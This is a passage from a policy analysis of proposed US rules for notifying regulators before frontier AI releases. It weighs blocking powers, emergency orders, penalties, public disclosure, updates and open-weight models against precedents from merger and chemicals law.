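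The sponsors of both bills would rely largely on private auditors. In a Q&A about the earlier draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) calls these auditors "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Khan doubts that auditing roughly five leading developers requires a private industry, and thinks government reviewers might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. The companies would choose and pay the private auditors. The earlier draft would also protect auditors from lawsuits over losses caused by models they had audited, which removes one reason for them to be careful.

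### A power to stop a release

The evidence favours giving the authority some power to object, and notice early enough to use it. The strongest evidence is that companies bought more of their competitors after the American merger exemption. The state AI laws, which give officials no power to stop a model, have had little visible effect, but this is much weaker evidence. CAISI's work with Anthropic is a counterexample, since CAISI had no power to block anything.

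Khan argues that without a power to block, OpenAI's evaluation would amount to "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". (A red team attacks a system to find its weaknesses.) Khan thinks this would be enough for most of the framework but not for catastrophes, which neither publicity nor a later lawsuit can undo.

There are four main arguments against a blocking power:

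- Delay. Officials may hold up safe models along with dangerous ones, as the backlog of new chemicals suggests.
- Incumbents. A large company can afford specialists to handle a review and has other products to sell while it waits. A start-up may have neither.
- Capture. Officials need the developers' expertise and will probably hire some of their staff. A company with influence over an authority that can block models could use it to hold back a rival.
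- Secrecy. Officials may judge models by standards that only some companies have seen. More than 25 groups objected to the White House's unpublished review framework partly for this reason, as Stan reported.

Some of these problems would exist even if the agency couldn't block deployment. The White House framework is voluntary and still secret, and Khan's concern about capture applies to OpenAI's evaluator too. Drafters can also limit the blocking power. Anthropic suggests letting the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing report or an outside evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, rather than on its own opinion of a model. The agency might also have to ask a court for any remedy.

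The FRONTIER Act relies more on time limits. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with a provisional order that expires after 45 days or a final order that expires after 90. Renewing a final order would require a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge the order in court.

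Opponents of the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders should compare them with the export controls that the government used against Anthropic in June. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) describes the administration as "fumbling toward using ever more drastic levers of state power". The Act would make emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might still be able to act on other grounds, but a developer would at least have a clear procedure for challenging the most likely kind of order.

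Under both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's options, officials might not see a developer's documents until launch day. OpenAI's plan would show them the model earlier but give them no power to act. Combining OpenAI's early evaluation with the Act's short, reviewable orders would come closer to merger law, in which officials have a limited time to review a deal and must justify any objection in court. Nobody has tried this for AI, so the case for it depends on how well the comparison with mergers holds.

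Such a law might also be hard to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state AI bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

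Opinion may be shifting. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a report that Newsom commissioned recommended in November 2026 that California be able to issue emergency shutdown orders. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra said he would start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January.

### Penalties for not filing

Most regimes with low filing rates had trouble catching companies that didn't file, so the evidence favours better detection over larger fines. A missing report on a public AI model is easy to notice, but officials are much less likely to discover an undeclared internal model or a quietly weakened safeguard. In those cases, whistleblower protections, which OpenAI, Anthropic and the Great American AI Act's sponsors all propose, may do more than higher fines.

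Fines still have to be large enough to deter violations. Both congressional bills would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, so a developer that withheld a report for 90 days could owe $90 million, far more than California allows for one violation. Anthropic proposes scaling penalties with worldwide revenue, which should keep them effective as companies grow. But heavy penalties for late filing can discourage a company from admitting it missed a notice, so the law should treat prompt corrections leniently.

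A government can also reward companies for taking part. In a letter to the White House in May, ARI suggested limiting federal contracts to developers that had completed an evaluation before release and received "a greenlight" (*Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026)). A company that wanted a contract would have to show that it had passed, so officials would not have to catch violators. The condition would work as an approval rule for government sales and have little effect on a company that sells mostly to consumers.

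### What to publish

There is little evidence that publishing notices improves products, but the case of Fable 5 shows that disclosure can change them. Anthropic had limited the model's ability to help build other advanced AI models. It first said that users would not see when Fable refused such a request and passed it to a weaker model. Anthropic reversed the decision to hide this from users after a backlash from people in the field, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. These critics understood the feature and had their own reasons to care about it. Outsiders might pay less attention to a subtle weakness in the safeguards against biological weapons.

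A sensible rule would require a confidential notice and a public summary. OpenAI's idea of publishing CAISI's findings alongside the developer's response is especially useful, because readers could see what changed after the evaluation. The developer should be able to withhold details of any weakness it has not yet fixed.

The case for publishing the authority's criteria is stronger, because developers could then design models to meet them. But if officials published the test questions, developers could train their models to pass the test. Officials could instead publish the abilities they test and the results that would worry them, and keep the questions secret.

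### Updates

Under the old chemicals law, a company could greatly change how it made or used a chemical after the review, usually without filing again. This is a moderate reason to require new notices for important updates. But if every update needed a full notice, officials would soon have more than they could read, and developers might save up small improvements for one large release. OpenAI warns against discouraging gradual releases for a similar reason.

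SB 53 and the congressional bills require a new report after a "substantial" modification. The bills leave officials to define the term. Anthropic proposes a clearer test, which would require a new system card if a model is materially more capable in a listed risk area than anything the developer has released before, or if the developer releases a comparable model with materially weaker safeguards. The second condition would cover a company that removes a filter without changing the model.

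Small changes could still add up. Suppose officials treat a 5 percent improvement on a test as material and a company releases ten updates, each 4 percent better than the last. None of the updates counts as material, but the tenth is about 48 percent better than the original. Drafters can prevent this by comparing each update with the last version that had a full notice, not with the version just before it.

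### Where the comparison with older regimes breaks down

There are only a handful of leading AI developers, so officials can know every company they regulate, which the FDA can't do for supplement makers. Failure to file should therefore be less of a problem than in the older regimes. But each developer has more bargaining power, and officials depend on them for technical knowledge. AI evaluators also often lack the reliable measures and the legal standard that merger reviewers have.

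Waiting periods are also a greater burden when products are replaced quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Fable 5 four months later. A 90-day wait, which is short for a chemical that may sell for decades, would have taken about three quarters of that interval. A period closer to the 30 days used for mergers seems more reasonable, although it would leave evaluators little time to evaluate the most capable models.

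The greatest difference concerns open models, whose weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or shut the model down after launch. Once it publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies or, as Khan notes, observe how people use them. Officials also found it hard to undo completed mergers. A chemical that has spread through a river is hard to collect too, but its manufacturer can at least stop making more, whereas people can keep copying a model's weights without its developer.

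A power that officials can use only after release is therefore worth very little for open models, and the case for a waiting period is much stronger. But a longer wait would put open developers at a disadvantage, and would achieve little if a foreign company had already published an equally capable model. Drafters could limit the longer wait to models that are materially more capable, in the risk areas the law covers, than any model already available to download.
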